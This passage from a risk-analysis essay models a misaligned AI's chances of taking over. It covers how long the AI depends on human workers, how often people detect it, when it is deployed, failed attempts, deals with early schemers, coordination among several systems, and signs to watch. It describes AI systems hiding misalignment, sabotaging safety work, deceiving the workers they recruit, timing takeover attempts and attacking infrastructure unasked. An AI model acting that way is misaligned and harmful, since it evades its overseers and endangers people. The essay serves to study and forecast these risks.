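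The formula assumes a constant detection rate, but a misaligned AI may weaken the tools people use to find it. *Dynamical models of AI governability*, from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, simulates this problem. In the model, some AI labor helps people oversee the next generation of systems and some undermines that oversight. With central values for the inputs, the uncooperative share settles at about 25% of all AI labor. It falls below 10% if cooperative systems accidentally produce uncooperative ones half as often as assumed, or if detection and repair work three to six times better. The model treats all misbehavior as though it spreads to later systems, which makes the central result too pessimistic for today's AI. But if the detection rate fell from 15% to 5% after the first five years, the risk in the short case would rise from 12% to 21%.

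### When the AI is deployed

The estimates so far assume that someone deploys the misaligned AI in year 0. An AI deployed later has a shorter wait, so people have less time to find it. An AI deployed after self-sufficiency doesn't have to wait. The table uses the original values, including 15% detection.

| Year of deployment | Risk in the short case | Risk in the long case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 2% |
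| 5 | 27% | 2% |
| 10 | 60% | 4% |
| 20 | 60% | 20% |
| 50 | 60% | 60% |

Developers release new models several times a year, and any of them might be misaligned. If the first misaligned AI is equally likely to arrive in year 0 or year 10, the average risk is 36% in the short case and 3% in the long case. Dependence on people therefore does little to reduce the risk from future AI systems, unless it lasts for decades or developers use the time to learn how to build safer ones. People might also have better defenses by then, which would lower the 60% figure.

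### Failed attempts, replacement and deals

The formula treats a failed attempt as no worse for the AI than doing nothing. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* argues that when success is far from certain, an AI has to consider how bad failure would be and what it could get peacefully. Suppose success is worth 1 to the AI, doing nothing is worth 0 and failure is worth −0.1. An immediate attempt then beats doing nothing only if its chance of success exceeds about 9%. In the long case, where an immediate attempt has a 2% chance, the AI would wait until year 20, and the risk would fall to 0.8%. If recruitment raised the immediate chance to 10%, the AI would act at once, so recruitment can make an attack worth trying as well as more likely to succeed.

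A misaligned AI may also lose its chance by being replaced, even if no one discovers that it is misaligned. *Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, considers misaligned AIs that have no more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control over the future. Redwood expects more capable models to replace them, and those models may have different goals, especially if developers deliberately change the training data between generations. If the AI in the short case also faced a 30% chance of replacement each year, it would do best to act at once, with a 2% chance of success. The chance of replacement matters to the AI's decision, but people should not count it as protection, because the new model may be misaligned too.

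Redwood Research suggests offering a misaligned AI a deal. Developers would donate money to a foundation to spend on the AI's behalf, and in return the AI would reveal that it is misaligned and stop sabotaging safety work. If the deal were worth 5% as much to the AI as a successful takeover, it would accept if its chance of taking over were 2% but refuse if that chance were 12%. A long dependence on people would make such deals cheaper. The main obstacle is that the AI has little reason to believe people will pay once it has exposed itself.

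An AI may also misjudge its timing. In the short case, it has a 2% chance of takeover if it acts at once and a 12% chance if it waits. In the long case, it may wrongly believe that it will no longer need people after ten years, so it waits and then makes an attempt with a 2% chance of success. Its overall chance is 0.4%, because people would probably have found it before then. With the other inputs fixed, any mistake about timing lowers the chance of takeover.

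Failed attempts can still kill people. Suppose 10% of them cause mass deaths, and count those as catastrophes too. The risk from an immediate attempt rises from 2% to about 12%, while the risk from waiting ten years in the short case rises only from 12% to 13%. Almost all the advantage of the long case disappears. An AI that makes an attempt it can't win could be nearly as dangerous as one that waits until it can succeed.

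Several misaligned systems might exist at once, each with about a 20% chance of avoiding correction for ten years. If there were five and their chances were independent, the chance that at least one would avoid correction would be 67%. That is too high for similar systems, because finding one would probably lead people to look for the others, and a test that exposed one copy of a model should expose every copy. But systems can also help each other. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents in an OpenAI test coordinated through an improvised message board, and 684 of them attacked another company's infrastructure without being asked (Graber, *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety*, 2026). An AI too weak to take over alone might also wait to join a later uprising by others (Carlsmith, *Scheming AIs*, 2023).

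### Inputs that move together

The same progress in AI could shorten the time a misaligned AI depends on people, make it better at persuading them, and help it avoid detection. Treating these as independent events understates the probability of this dangerous combination.

Suppose, for illustration, that progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. If it is fast, there is an 80% chance that AI becomes self-sufficient within ten years and an 80% chance that a misaligned AI stays hidden that long. If it is slow, both chances are 20%. Each chance averages 50%, and multiplying those averages gives 25%. But the true chance that both happen is 34%, which comes from multiplying the chances within each case first (64% if fast, 4% if slow) and then averaging.

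Estimating the chance of the later event on the assumption that the earlier one has happened avoids this error. In the example, if AI has become self-sufficient within ten years, progress was probably fast, so the chance that the misaligned AI has stayed hidden is 68%. Multiplying 50% by 68% gives the correct 34%. Carlsmith warns that people find this hard because they don't fully imagine a world in which the earlier premises have come true. His own overall estimate was about 5% when he published the report, but it ranged from 1% to 40% when he tried low and high values for his premises.

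*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) measures some of these inputs together. It defines loss of control as a combination of a misaligned motive, the capability to do harm and the ability to evade monitoring, and uses 29 tasks to test models for all three. The scores predict how often models fail in simulated scenarios, but nobody can yet check them against a real loss of control. They also don't measure how many workers an AI would need.

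The estimates also leave out the gradual loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats this as a separate path because it need not begin with a disaster. The risk from this path would add to the estimates above, and an AI's need for technicians would do little to prevent it.

### Observations that should change the estimate

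Cotra and Lee named several things to watch over the next two or three years. Cotra would like to see a graph of how quickly robot hands improve and to know whether anyone could build a great hand for $100 million. If so, the obstacle is cost, which usually falls as production grows, so the risk estimate should go up. The estimate should go down if nobody knows how to build one at any price.

The table adds observations about recruitment and detection to the ones about robots. "Up" means a higher conditional risk.

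| Observation | What it changes | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Robot hands reliably do work that nobody can see, such as joining a hidden connector | Robots replace workers sooner | Up |
| Humanoid output keeps doubling every year, and more of the robots go into factories and power plants | Robots replace workers sooner | Up |
| Robots still need frequent, expensive repairs after years of mass production | Robots replace workers later | Down |
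| TSMC needs far fewer people to maintain its machines | The minimum workforce shrinks | Up |
| An AI runs a large human workforce for months without help | Immediate success becomes more likely | Up |
| Workers quickly discover and report AI systems that hire them under false pretenses | Immediate success becomes less likely | Down |
| New tests of older models find little misbehavior that the original tests missed | Detection is better than people feared | Down |
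| Developers take longer to find serious incidents | Detection is getting worse | Up |

Cotra and Lee disagree about how to interpret a future in which robots improve rapidly but factories make few humanoids. Lee would take it as a sign that people will keep an essential role. Cotra would look at how much of the AI production stack still needs people, whatever the robots look like. Her measure is closer to the formula's input, because an AI's chance of success depends on how many workers it has to keep. Humanoids are easier to count, but their number is only an indirect sign of that dependence.

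A long gap between the arrival of capable robots and their widespread use should also lower the risk estimate. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay widespread adoption in the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the necessary abilities exist. If capable robots had been on sale for five years and people still did most of the maintenance in fabs and power plants, her dates would look too early.

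The most useful evidence about detection would come from running new tests on old models. EleutherAI predicts that newer tests will reveal misbehavior that earlier ones missed, and finds support for this in the reports Anthropic publishes with its models. This suggests that developers have been catching less than they thought, although it also shows that their tests are improving. A low rate of observed misbehavior is weaker evidence of safety, because in EleutherAI's simulations every future in which people keep control has a counterpart in which they lose it and the observed misbehavior looks almost the same.
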